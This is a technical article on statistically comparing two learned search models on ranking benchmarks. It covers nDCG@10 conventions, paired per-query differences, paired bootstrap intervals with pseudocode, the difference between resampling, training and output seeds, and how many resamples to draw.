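# Comparing two learned models on ranking benchmarks: paired bootstrap intervals, seeds and matched serving conditions

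## What a ranking benchmark measures and what a comparison claims

A ranking benchmark is a standard test for search systems, made up of a fixed set of search requests, a fixed collection of documents and a record of which documents answer which request. A system scores well by placing the right documents near the top of its results. To compare two learned models, researchers run both on the same requests and see which has the higher average score. The order of results also matters beyond search pages, because a chatbot that looks things up receives only the first few (Gruber, 2026, *Decision Models as Rerankers*).

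Suppose model A averages 0.54 on a benchmark and model B averages 0.53. The gap may come from the chance selection of searches in the benchmark, luck in a single training run, or the software around the models. Telling these causes apart requires knowing how the benchmark scores each search.

### Queries, corpus and judgments

A *query* is one search request (older papers call it a topic), and the *corpus* is the collection of documents. The *relevance judgments*, often shortened to "qrels", record which documents answer each query and how well. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) put 18 English datasets into a common format with these three parts, and much recent work on ranking uses some or all of those datasets.

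The datasets differ greatly. SciFact, whose queries are scientific claims, has 300 queries, 5,183 documents and an average of 1.1 relevant documents per query. TREC-COVID, which covers the pandemic literature, has only 50 queries but 171,332 documents, with an average of 493.5 relevant documents per query. SciFact labels documents as relevant or not relevant, while TREC-COVID grades them 0, 1 or 2. TREC-COVID has 8.6 million query-document pairs, too many for people to read, so assessors judged only documents that existing search systems had retrieved. The usual scoring counts every unjudged document as not relevant.

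### From a query to a ranked list

One TREC-COVID query is "what is the origin of COVID-19", and one of its relevant documents is a computational biology paper on where the virus came from. Two kinds of learned model can help rank that paper at the top.

An *encoder* turns a piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that closeness between vectors represents relevance. The system encodes the whole corpus in advance and stores the vectors in an index. It then encodes each query as it arrives and looks for the document vectors that have the highest dot product with the query vector. With a flat index, the simplest kind, the system scans every vector and keeps the best few (Lin, 2024, *Operational Advice for Dense and Sparse Retrievers*). *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (Tatar and Şener, 2026) describes one such pipeline on SciFact. Its encoder, BGE-M3, receives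 a document's title, a line break and the text, and returns 1,024 numbers. The pipeline scales each vector to length one, so the dot product of two vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them. It breaks exact ties by the alphabetical order of the document identifiers.

A *reranker* works on a much shorter list, the *candidate list* of perhaps 50 or 100 documents from an earlier search step. It gives each document a new score, and the system sorts them again by those scores. Many rerankers process the query together with one candidate at a time, so none of that work can happen before the query arrives. Some of the 31 systems in Gruber's comparison answer yes or no to whether a passage is relevant, and the probability of "yes" becomes the score. Tatar and Şener pass the encoder's top 50 documents to a reranker of this type. If the encoder ranked the paper on the virus's origin 37th,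 the reranker could move it to first place, but if the encoder ranked it 51st, the reranker would not receive it.

### nDCG@10

The most common score for a ranked list is nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain at rank 10. It goes back to Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance*, who started from two observations: a highly relevant document is worth more to the user than a marginal one, and any document is worth less the further down it appears, because the user may never get that far. In the form that is now usual,

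$$\mathrm{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \mathrm{nDCG@10} = \frac{\mathrm{DCG@10}}{\mathrm{IDCG@10}},$$

where $r_i$ is the grade of the document at rank $i$, and IDCG@10 is the DCG@10 of the best possible ordering. The result lies between 0 and 1. (Järvelin and Kekäläinen divided by $\log_2 i$ from rank 2 on, which leaves the top two ranks with equal weight.)

Suppose a query has three relevant documents, one of grade 2 and two of grade 1. Model A puts the two grade-1 documents at ranks 1 and 2 and the grade-2 document at rank 3. Model B puts the grade-2 document at rank 1, one grade-1 document at rank 5, and the other outside its top ten.

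| Rank | Divisor | A: grade | A: credit | B: grade | B: credit | Ideal: grade | Ideal: credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1 | 1.000 | 2 | 2.000 | 2 | 2.000 |
| 2 | 1.585 | 1 | 0.631 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.631 |
| 3 | 2.000 | 2 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 2.322 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.585 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.387 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 2.631 | | 2.387 | | 3.131 |

Model A scores 2.631 / 3.131 = 0.840 and model B scores 2.387 / 3.131 = 0.762. The *per-query difference*, A's score minus B's on the same query, is 0.078.

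The ideal ordering is built from all the relevant documents in the judgments, including any the system missed, so documents missing from the candidate list limit the score a reranker can reach. On two of Gruber's test sets, the candidate list contains a relevant document for only 18 to 20% of the queries, so even a perfect reranker would average no more than about 0.2.

Papers differ in how much credit they give each grade. The calculation above uses linear gain, where a grade-2 document counts twice as much as a grade-1 document. With exponential gain, the credit for grade $r$ is $2^{r}-1$, so a grade-2 document counts three times as much. *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (2015) lists both as typical. Fröbe, Gienapp and colleagues give the exponential form as the usual definition in *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents*, and PyTorch's *ignite.metrics.rec_sys.NDCG*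 uses it by default. The standard scoring program trec_eval uses linear gain, as Gruber notes.

The choice of gain formula can reverse a result. Under exponential gain, model A's score in the example falls to 0.758 and model B's rises to 0.820, which puts B ahead by 0.062. The choice matters on TREC-COVID, which has graded judgments, but not on SciFact, where judgments are binary and both formulas give a relevant document a credit of 1.

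Bugs in scoring code can distort results more than differences in convention do. *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems* (2022), a comparison of software libraries, found that one library gave a score of 0.463 where others gave 0.093 for the same data, because it did not divide by the ideal score. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) wrote their own scoring code and checked that it agreed exactly with a standard library. A comparison of two models should at minimum score both with the same code and settings.

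### The headline number is a mean

The figure in a results table is the average of the per-query scores. For $n$ queries, with $s_A(q)$ as model A's nDCG@10 on query $q$,

$$\bar{s}_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n} s_A(q).$$

Every query has the same weight. On SciFact, Tatar and Şener report 0.641 for their encoder alone and 0.780 for the encoder followed by the better of two rerankers. Each number is the average of 300 query scores, and some queries may well have scored lower with the reranker.

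When a benchmark has few queries, the mean can depend heavily on one or two of them. A change on a single query can shift the average by at most 1/300, or about 0.003, on SciFact, which has 300 queries, but by as much as 0.02 on TREC-COVID, which has 50. Competing models often differ by less than 0.02. The six best systems in Gruber's overall ranking are within 0.004 of one another, though that average covers 35 test sets.

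The mean also depends on which queries are included. BM25, a formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query, returned nothing for 15 of the 323 queries in NFCorpus, a medical dataset. Gruber excluded those 15 for every system, which raised BM25's score from 0.322 to 0.337 without changing its rankings. When a model refused a query or its provider blocked it, Gruber scored that query 0. Dropping such queries would have graded each system on its own subset and rewarded a model for refusing the hard ones.

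### Three claims in "A beats B"

In its narrowest sense, "A beats B" compares two *checkpoints*, which are sets of weights, each produced by one finished training run. It means that A would also score higher on average over further queries of the same kind. The uncertainty comes from the choice of queries, since another 50 questions about COVID-19 would have given somewhat different averages. The paired bootstrap is the usual way to measure this uncertainty. It redraws the benchmark's queries at random many times to see how much the mean difference varies.

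Researchers who propose a new way to train encoders usually want to make a broader claim than this, that the method is better and not just the one model it produced. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) calls the model an "artifact" and the method a "procedure". Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, so the same procedure produces a different model each time. To show this variation, Sellam and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that many encoders and rerankers start from, 25 times. On most of their tests, which were language-understanding tasks and not rankings, the original BERT's score fell within the spread of the 25 new models' scores.

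A claim about a training method therefore has to account for training randomness as well as the choice of queries. Resampling the queries doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. The obvious obstacle to training more models is compute, since each of the 25 runs took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips.

A comparison can also be between whole systems, each with its own encoder, index and perhaps reranker. Such a comparison includes the *serving conditions*, which are everything between a model's weights and the ranked list: the input format, the index, the numerical precision, the candidate list and the handling of ties.

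BM25 gives a sense of their size, because it has no trained weights that could differ. On SciFact, with nominally the same queries, corpus and judgments, Thakur and colleagues obtained an nDCG@10 of 0.665, Lin 0.679 and Fischer and colleagues 0.652. Thakur and colleagues indexed title and text as separate fields, while Lin joined them into one. Fischer and colleagues attributed the gap between their score and the published 0.665 to implementation details and tokenisation, the way software splits text into units. Learned models can be affected in the same way. The encoder SPECTER scored 0.479 on SciFact as Fischer and colleagues had deployed it, and 0.494 once they gave it text in its standard input format.

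If the claim is about whole systems, differences in serving conditions are part of what the buyer gets, so a system that leads because of a better index is still the better system. But these differences confound a claim about checkpoints or training methods, and the experimenter has to make them equal for both models.

Some papers measure each component's contribution separately. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026), which presents an encoder for indirectly worded queries and a reranking step, compares its full system with two reduced versions. One omits distillation, the part of training in which a model learns from another model's outputs, and the other omits the reranker. On the mathematics queries, distillation raises nDCG@10 by 0.024, with a 95% interval from −0.003 to 0.050, and the reranker raises it by 0.031, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.055. On the queries about writing, distillation adds 0.116,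 and the system uses no reranker. These separate contributions can't be inferred from the full system's lead over a rival. Both intervals come from resampling queries, so the one for distillation doesn't include variation between training runs.

### Three kinds of seed

Computers produce random-looking choices from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same choices. The *resampling seed* fixes which queries the bootstrap draws. The *training seed* fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. The *output seed* fixes the random choices a generative model makes when it samples its answer, for instance when a language model writes a ranking.

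Papers tend to give only a seed's number, which makes different kinds of seed easy to confuse. Tatar and Şener use seed 42 both for their bootstrap and to pick the filler documents for one of their candidate pools, and a hundred further seeds to shuffle documents with tied scores. None of these is a training seed. *When Do Anchor-Based Pointwise LLM Rerankers Help?* (2026) reports 10,000 resamples and seed 929, which lets others redraw the same sets of queries but doesn't show how the rerankers would vary if someone trained or ran them again.

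*Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers* (2026) measures two sources of variation separately, by evaluating each method under eight "oracle seeds" and by running a bootstrap over queries. Fixing the resampling seed can still leave large variation between runs. Fischer and colleagues fixed theirs, but two runs of a language model with the same setup, a day apart and with random sampling switched on, differed by 0.035 in accuracy on 199 questions.

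## Why the interval belongs on the per-query difference

For a single model, the usual measure of uncertainty from the choice of queries is the *standard error*, which estimates how far the average score would typically move from one selection of queries to the next. It equals the standard deviation of the per-query scores divided by √n, where n is the number of queries. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) justifies this for tests of language models by treating the questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen "super-population".

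Comparing two models requires the standard error of the difference between their average scores. This can't be calculated from each model's standard error alone, because it also depends on how strongly the two models' scores correlate across queries.

### The variance of a difference

Models A and B score $a_i$ and $b_i$ on query $i$, and the per-query difference is $d_i = a_i - b_i$. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so the headline gap is the same either way. If the queries are independent draws, the variance of the average difference is the variance of a single difference divided by the number of queries, $n$.

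The variance of a single difference follows from a little algebra. The deviation of $d$ from its mean is A's deviation minus B's deviation:

$$d-\mu_d = (a-\mu_A)-(b-\mu_B).$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives A's squared deviation, plus B's squared deviation, minus twice the product of the two. The average of each squared deviation is a variance, and the average of the product is the *covariance*. So

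$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar a-\bar b)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{n}.$$

The covariance is positive when the two models tend to score above their own averages on the same queries, as search models usually do. Almost any ranker does well on a query that names a rare protein and poorly on a vague one, and different systems often fail for the same reason, such as missing the same aspect of the request. Scores also vary widely between queries. *Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems Using Structural Equation Modelling* (2018) cites a finding that one system's scores vary across queries at least about as much as different systems' scores vary on one query.

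Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, writes the same idea as a model of each score:

$$\text{score} = \text{overall mean} + \text{model effect} + \text{question effect} + \text{residual}.$$

Subtracting one model's score from the other's removes the question effect, which both models share. The remainder is the difference between the models, plus any effect specific to one model on one question. An unpaired analysis treats the scores as if they came from two unrelated sets of questions, so it leaves out the covariance between the two models' scores. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes this as counting the variation between easy and hard tasks twice.

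The formula becomes simpler when both models' scores are equally spread out. Let $s$ be the standard error of either model's average and $\rho$ the correlation between their per-query scores, which is the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Then

$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar a-\bar b)=s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

| Correlation ρ | Standard error of the difference | Gap at which the 95% interval reaches zero | Queries per model for the same precision without pairing |
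|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41s | 2.77s | n |
| 0.5 | 1.00s | 1.96s | 2n |
| 0.8 | 0.63s | 1.24s | 5n |
| 0.95 | 0.32s | 0.62s | 20n |

If the two models' per-query scores have a correlation of 0.8, testing both models on the same 300 queries is as precise as testing each on a separate set of 1,500.

### Ten queries worked through

Here are constructed scores for two models on ten queries.

| Query | Model A | Model B | Difference |
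|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.86 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Mean | 0.525 | 0.485 | 0.040 |

Each model's scores range from about 0.1 to 0.9, while the per-query differences range only from −0.01 to 0.08. The standard deviation is 0.273 for A, 0.276 for B and 0.026 for the differences. Dividing by √10 gives standard errors of about 0.087 for each model and 0.0083 for the mean difference.

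Without the covariance, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.0864² + 0.0872²), or about 0.123. The gap of 0.040 would then be about a third of a standard error, which looks like noise. The paired calculation includes the covariance and puts the same gap 4.8 standard errors from zero.

The correlation between the two columns is 0.995, which is higher than usual for two real rankers. If it were 0.8 with the same spreads, the standard error would be about 0.055, and ten queries would be too few to establish a gap of 0.040. Pairing helps a lot in this example because A beats B by a similar small margin on both easy and hard queries.

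### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Results tables and bar charts often give each model its own interval, and readers check whether the two intervals overlap. Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, describe this check as common among data analysts. It gives the wrong answer in the ten-query example. The separate 95% intervals, 0.33 to 0.72 for A and 0.29 to 0.68 for B, overlap almost completely, although A is better on nine of the ten queries.

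Checking whether two separate intervals overlap can miss a difference even when the groups are independent. Each 95% interval extends 1.96s either side of its mean, so the two stop overlapping only when the means are 3.92s apart, but the interval on the difference excludes zero once the gap exceeds 2.77s. Cumming and Finch, in *Inference by Eye* (2005), calculate that when two such intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.006, far below the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two true means were equal. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings of statistics, gives an example with unequal spreads. The intervals 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, yet a test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.03.

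Pairing widens the discrepancy between checking whether the two models' intervals overlap and checking whether the interval on their difference excludes zero. If the models' per-query scores have a correlation of 0.8 and each mean has standard error s, the 95% interval on the difference excludes zero for any gap above 1.24s, but the separate intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.92s. A gap of 2s is more than three standard errors of the difference from zero, yet the separate intervals still overlap by about half their length.

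A second rule of thumb also fails here because it depends on the two groups or studies being independent. Under that rule, if one group's 95% interval contains the other group's mean, the difference is not significant at the 5% level. In the ten-query example, each model's interval contains the other's mean, yet the difference is nearly five standard errors from zero.

If two separate 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant however the two models' scores are correlated, because the standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors. But a researcher who requires the intervals not to overlap will dismiss most of the real differences that a benchmark could have detected.

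Shorter bars can make overlap match significance for one pair of models, but the right length depends on the correlation between their scores. For independent means with equal spreads, bars of about 1.39s either side stop overlapping exactly when the difference becomes significant. *Confidence intervals for dependent data* (Afshartous and Preston, 2010) extends this approach to correlated data. At a correlation of 0.8, the bars would have to be 0.62s either side, less than half as long. A chart of ten models has 45 pairs, each with its own correlation, so no single set of bars can be right for all of them.

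Cumming and Finch advise readers of paired data to look only at the interval on the mean difference, and call the separate intervals "irrelevant" for judging that difference. The half-width of the interval on the difference can be anything from almost zero to about twice that of a separate interval, depending on the correlation between the paired measurements, so the separate widths are "not even the roughest of guides for inference". Cumming and Finch also cite a study in which a large majority of researchers overlooked a statement that the data were paired and read the error bars as if the groups were independent.

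This has a practical consequence for anyone comparing published models. Two averages, each with its own "±", don't contain enough information to recover the paired interval, and neither do two averages alone. One needs the per-query scores or at least their correlation. Given the correlation, a formula in Miller recovers the paired standard error from the separate ones:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B\,\rho}.$$

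Miller recommends that technical reports include the difference, its paired standard error and the correlation for each pair of models. Publishing a ranking model's score on each query is even more useful, because others can then compare their own models with it.

### The paired bootstrap, step by step

The formulas so far give a standard error, which yields an interval if the mean difference is roughly normally distributed. The *bootstrap* gives an interval without that assumption by simulating the choice of queries. We cannot draw new benchmarks from the super-population, so the bootstrap uses the benchmark's n queries as a stand-in for it. Each resample consists of n queries drawn from these with replacement, so some queries appear more than once and others not at all.

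```
input:  a[1..n], b[1..n]     # scores; position i is the same query in both
        resamples            # how many times to redraw, e.g. 10,000

for i = 1 to n:
    d[i] = a[i] - b[i]
observed = mean(d)

for k = 1 to resamples:
    pick n positions from 1..n at random, with replacement
    result[k] = mean of d at those positions

sort result
lower = 2.5th percentile of result
upper = 97.5th percentile of result
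output observed, lower, upper
```

With 10,000 resamples, the lower limit is roughly the 250th value in the sorted list and the upper limit roughly the 9,750th. The range between them, called the *percentile interval*, contains the middle 95% of the simulated differences. If it excludes zero, researchers usually call the difference significant at the 5% level.

Suppose one random resample of the ten-query example draws queries 3, 7, 7, 1, 10, 4, 6, 9, 2 and 6. Queries 6 and 7 count twice, and queries 5 and 8 drop out. The ten differences are 0.08, 0.07, 0.07, 0.05, 0.02, 0.02, −0.01, 0.05, 0.03 and −0.01. They add up to 0.37, so the first simulated result is their mean, 0.037.

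On this draw, A averages 0.610 and B averages 0.573. Both averages rose by more than 0.08 because the draw left out two hard queries, but the difference between them changed by only 0.003. Over many draws, the percentile interval for the difference is about 0.024 to 0.055.

Published protocols differ slightly in the order of operations. Tatar and Şener average the per-query differences on each draw, as in the pseudocode. *CoHyDE* (2026), which trains a query rewriter together with an encoder to find software tools, averages each system's scores on the drawn queries and then subtracts. For a mean, the two orders give the same result if both systems use the same drawn queries.

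### Why both models need the same draw

Suppose a programmer resamples the two models separately. Model A gets the draw above and averages 0.610. Model B gets a different draw, say queries 5, 2, 10, 3, 7, 1, 4, 8, 9 and 5, and averages 0.414. The simulated difference is 0.196, about five times the real gap, and most of it arises because B's draw happened to contain harder queries. After thousands of such draws, the interval runs from roughly −0.19 to 0.27. Resampling separately removes the covariance between the two models' scores, so the interval is unpaired.

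Both models were evaluated on the same queries. A new benchmark with unusually hard queries would lower both averages, and the bootstrap has to reproduce that shared effect. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), a study of what language models represent internally, specifies in its protocol that each replicate uses the same sampled identifiers for both systems.

Pairing can also break before any resampling begins. If one score file lists the queries in a different order from the other, subtracting them line by line compares A on one query with B on another. Both averages and the gap between them are still correct, so nothing in the results table looks wrong. Only the interval changes, and it is usually too wide. Matching the files by query identifier prevents this and reveals any query missing from one file, which would otherwise shift every later line by one.

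The size of the gap also matters, because with enough queries the interval can exclude zero even when the difference is too small for any user to notice. Gruber takes the middle 95% of the resampled differences, as in the pseudocode, but calls a difference significant only if the interval excludes zero and the difference is at least 0.01 nDCG@10. Two systems within 0.004 of each other are "level" whatever their interval. These cut-offs are conventions, but they help prevent tiny gaps on a large benchmark from being reported as findings.

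### What the bootstrap adds to a t interval

For a plain mean there is an older method that needs no simulation. The *paired t interval* is

$$\bar d \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the per-query differences and $t_{n-1}$ is a multiplier from Student's t distribution. The multiplier allows for the fact that $s_d$ is itself an estimate. For a 95% interval it is 2.26 with 10 queries, 2.01 with 50 and 1.97 with 300. In the ten-query example the interval is 0.040 ± 2.26 × 0.0083, or 0.021 to 0.059.

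The bootstrap interval for the same data, 0.024 to 0.055, is narrower because of two small-sample effects, not because resampling adds information. First, with infinitely many resamples, the standard deviation of the resampled means would be the ordinary standard error multiplied by √((n−1)/n), which for ten queries is 0.0079 instead of 0.0083. Second, the percentile interval doesn't account for the uncertainty in $s_d$, whereas the t interval does so by using a larger multiplier. Both effects shrink as the number of queries grows. With 300 queries, the standard errors differ by less than 0.2%, and the multipliers are almost equal.

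For this reason Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for an ordinary average over many questions, and reserves it for complicated estimators or sampling schemes. That seems right as far as the arithmetic goes. For a mean nDCG@10 over several hundred independent queries, the bootstrap and the t interval give practically the same result, and the t interval needs no resample count or seed. The bootstrap can reflect skew in the differences, because its limits need not be equally far from the mean, but with several hundred differences the sampling distribution of the mean is usually close to normal.

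The bootstrap becomes useful when the quantity of interest isn't a plain mean. Suppose the claim is that A scores 8% higher than B in relative terms. In the example, the ratio of the averages is 0.525/0.485, or 1.082. No simple t formula covers a ratio, but the bootstrap needs only one changed line, which divides A's average by B's on each draw. On the draw worked by hand, the result is 0.610/0.573, or 1.065. This calculation requires both columns of scores, not just their differences.

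The same approach works for medians, for averages that give several datasets equal weight, and for unusual summaries of ranking quality, so a researcher doesn't have to derive or look up a standard error formula for each new statistic. *Evaluating Information Retrieval Metrics Based on Bootstrap Hypothesis Tests* (2007) applied bootstrap tests to seven ranking metrics, some of them based on the geometric mean, which gives more weight to queries with low scores.

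Neither method can correct for a poor set of queries. Both assume that the benchmark's queries are a fair sample of the searches that matter and, in the forms given here, that the queries are independent.

### How much pairing gains

When the two models' per-query scores have equal variance, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the scores, so a higher correlation gives a larger gain.

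Miller considers a theoretical case in which two models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, contain no randomness from the models' own output, and have a correlation of 0.5. Each model's scores then have a variance of 1/12, and their covariance is 1/24. Miller states that pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9 (before dividing by the number of questions). However, the formula in the same paper gives 1/6 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, which is a cut of half. A cut of a third would correspond to a correlation of 1/3.

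The same slip affects Miller's estimate of how large a test should be. Miller calculates that a test needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.03 at the 5% level. With a variance of 1/12, the answer is 727, or 1,454 without pairing. Miller's broader advice that a new test should have at least 1,000 questions is therefore somewhat more cautious than the example requires. SciFact and TREC-COVID are both much smaller than even 727 questions, so the scores of two rankers on those benchmarks would need to correlate much more strongly than 0.5 before a gap of 0.03 became easy to detect.

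The gain from pairing can be modest on real test results. Mandujano Reyes compared six language models of similar accuracy on 1,497 shared multiple-choice questions. The standard error of the difference between two models was about 0.016 without pairing and 0.0128 with it, so pairing cut the variance by roughly a third. Of the 15 pairs of models, five differed significantly at the uncorrected 5% level whether or not the test was paired. Pairing had a larger effect on a single test of whether all six models were equal, lowering the p-value from 0.013 to 0.0005.

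Unequal spreads also limit the gain from pairing. The covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so pairing removes little variance if one model's scores hardly vary. If B's standard deviation is a tenth of A's, even a perfect correlation reduces the variance of the difference by only about 20%. A baseline that scores close to zero on nearly every query would have this effect.

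*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026), a study of image recognition, compared scores on altered pictures with scores on the originals. Under digital corruptions, the paired variance was about a third of the unpaired variance, so pairing reduced the standard error by about 40%. Under the most extreme form of "recapture", where scores on the altered pictures barely varied, the two variances were close and pairing reduced the standard error by less than 10%.

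A third limit applies to rerankers that sample their output at random. The random variation in A's answer to a query is independent of the variation in B's, so subtracting one from the other doesn't cancel it. Suppose that each answer is either right or wrong, that the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, and that these chances have a correlation of 0.5 between the models. By Miller's formulas, pairing then reduces the variance by only a sixth, from 1/2 to 5/12. Averaging several answers to each question before comparing the models reduces the random variation and restores most of the benefit of pairing.

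The correlation between the two models' per-query scores could be negative, for instance if A were strong where B was weak. The paired interval would then be wider than the unpaired one, but it would still be correct, because the gap would depend heavily on which kinds of queries the benchmark contained. Cumming and Finch note that negative correlations are rare in practice. When the correlation is positive, pairing improves precision without more model runs, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends it as a way to gain statistical power "for free".

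## How many resamples to draw, and what a fixed resampling seed does

The paired bootstrap draws queries at random, so two runs on the same scores will give slightly different intervals. The size of the difference depends on the number of resamples, usually written B. Many researchers also fix the resampling seed. Neither a large B nor a fixed seed can make up for a benchmark with too few queries.

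### Two sources of error

*Statistical Inference* (2016) divides the bootstrap's inaccuracy into two parts. *Statistical error* arises because the benchmark's n queries only approximate the wider population of searches. *Simulation error* arises because the computer draws a limited number of resamples rather than all possible ones. Even ten queries allow ten billion ordered resamples. Increasing the number of resamples, B, brings the interval closer to the one that unlimited resampling would give, but doesn't change that ideal interval.

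Suppose the mean difference on 300 queries has a standard error of 0.010 nDCG@10. The ideal 95% interval extends about 0.020 on either side of the mean, and going from 1,000 resamples to a million doesn't narrow it. Halving its width would take about four times as many queries, or 1,200.

*ItColBERT* (2026), which presents a search model for Italian, uses one dataset with only 200 queries, where nDCG@10 has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. Its comparisons use 2,000 resamples. At that standard error, the simulation error at each end of the interval is less than 0.002, so more resamples would help very little.

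### The simulation error of an endpoint

The lower end of a 95% percentile interval is the 2.5th percentile of the resampled differences. Each resampled difference independently has probability p = 0.025 of falling below the ideal 2.5th percentile, q, so the number below q follows a binomial distribution. With B resamples, the fraction below q has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/B). For 1,000 resamples this is 0.0049, so typically between 20 and 30 differences fall below q, rather than exactly 25.

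Converting this into units of nDCG requires the density of the resampled differences at q, written g(q). Where the differences are tightly packed, moving five places along the sorted list barely changes the value. Where they are sparse, the same five places cover a larger distance. Dividing by the density gives

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat q)\approx\frac{1}{g(q)}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{B}}.$$

If the resampled differences are roughly normal with standard error σ, their density at the 2.5th percentile is 0.0584/σ. Dividing √(0.025 × 0.975), or 0.156, by this density and by √B gives a simulation error of about 2.67σ/√B at both the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, where B is the number of resamples. With σ = 0.010, the error is about 0.0008 at 1,000 resamples, 0.0003 at 10,000 and 0.0001 at 100,000. Each extra decimal place of accuracy requires a hundred times as many resamples.

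The normal formula is less accurate when the results are skewed. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, drew 10,000 resamples of 23 telephone repair times and got an interval of 10.09 to 25.40 for the mean. Hesterberg then estimated the simulation error by resampling the 10,000 bootstrap results, a method that works for any statistic. The error was 0.066 at the lower end and 0.141 at the upper end, whereas the normal formula gives about 0.11 for both. The upper end is less certain because the long right tail contains fewer results. With several hundred queries, the mean difference is usually much less skewed, so the normal formula works well.

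### The simulation error of a p-value

Many papers report a p-value beside the interval. A bootstrap p-value is also a fraction of random draws, so the same binomial reasoning applies. Dividing the standard deviation of the fraction by p gives the relative error:

$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}(\hat p)}{p}\approx\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pB}}.$$

Smucker, Allan and Carterette (2007), in *A Comparison of Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, use this formula with a one-sided p, so a two-sided p-value has to be halved first. At p = 0.05, a relative error of 10% takes about 1,900 draws. Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019) calculate in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* that reducing the error to 1% takes 190,000. Their printed equation for the relative error omits the division by p, but their count is right.

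Estimating a small p-value takes more resamples because fewer of them fall in the tail. Fischer and colleagues report p < 0.001 for several differences in accuracy, using 1,000 resamples. A bootstrap p-value that low means that none of the resampled differences crossed zero, which could easily happen even if the ideal one-sided p-value were 0.002. This hardly matters for their main comparison, where the gap of 0.487 is about twelve standard errors. For a gap of three standard errors, 1,000 resamples would be too few to support "p < 0.001".

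### How many are enough

Bradley Efron, who invented the bootstrap, suggested in 1993 that 200 resamples were enough for a standard error and 1,000 for a confidence interval. The argument for such small numbers is that simulation error is small compared with sampling error. A new set of queries would move each endpoint by about σ or more, whereas the simulation error at B = 1,000 is 0.084σ. Independent errors combine as squares, so simulation adds less than half a percent to the total error.

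Hesterberg objects that this is the wrong comparison. The data are fixed when the analysis begins, and two people analysing the same data shouldn't reach different conclusions because of their random draws. Too few resamples make some intervals too wide and others too narrow, but these errors roughly balance out, so 95% intervals can still contain the true value about 95% of the time. Hesterberg compares this to flipping a coin to choose between a 96% interval and a 94% one.

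Hesterberg's own target is that the reported 2.5th percentile should, with 95% probability, lie between the ideal 2.25th and 2.75th percentiles. This requires

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.025\times0.975}{B}}\le 0.0025,$$

or about 15,000 resamples. With 1,000, the corresponding range is from about the 1.5th to the 3.5th percentile. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use and more when a result is borderline. That seems right for ranking benchmarks, where the extra resamples involve only arithmetic on a few hundred saved numbers and usually take seconds.

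Researchers can also choose B for a particular dataset. Using the method in Andrews and Buchinsky (2000), *A Three‐step Method for Choosing the Number of Bootstrap Repetitions*, they set an acceptable percentage deviation from the result that unlimited resamples would give, then calculate the B needed to achieve it.

Some papers use counts such as 999 resamples. Hall (1986) gives a reason in *On the Number of Bootstrap Simulations Required to Construct a Confidence Interval*. For an interval that resamples a t statistic, Hall's coverage result requires the confidence level to be a multiple of 1/(B+1), where B is the number of resamples. With 999 resamples, 95% is exactly 950/1,000. For the percentile interval on a mean difference, using 999 resamples instead of 1,000 shifts an endpoint by at most about one place in the sorted list of resampled differences, while simulation error typically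 shifts it by about five.

### What a fixed seed does

The same seed, software and query order give the same interval to the last digit. This helps with checking code and reproducing a published table, but it doesn't make the interval more accurate. On average, the interval from seed 42 is no closer to the ideal one than the interval from seed 43. Rerunning the analysis with the same seed also doesn't show how large the simulation error is, because every run makes the same draws.

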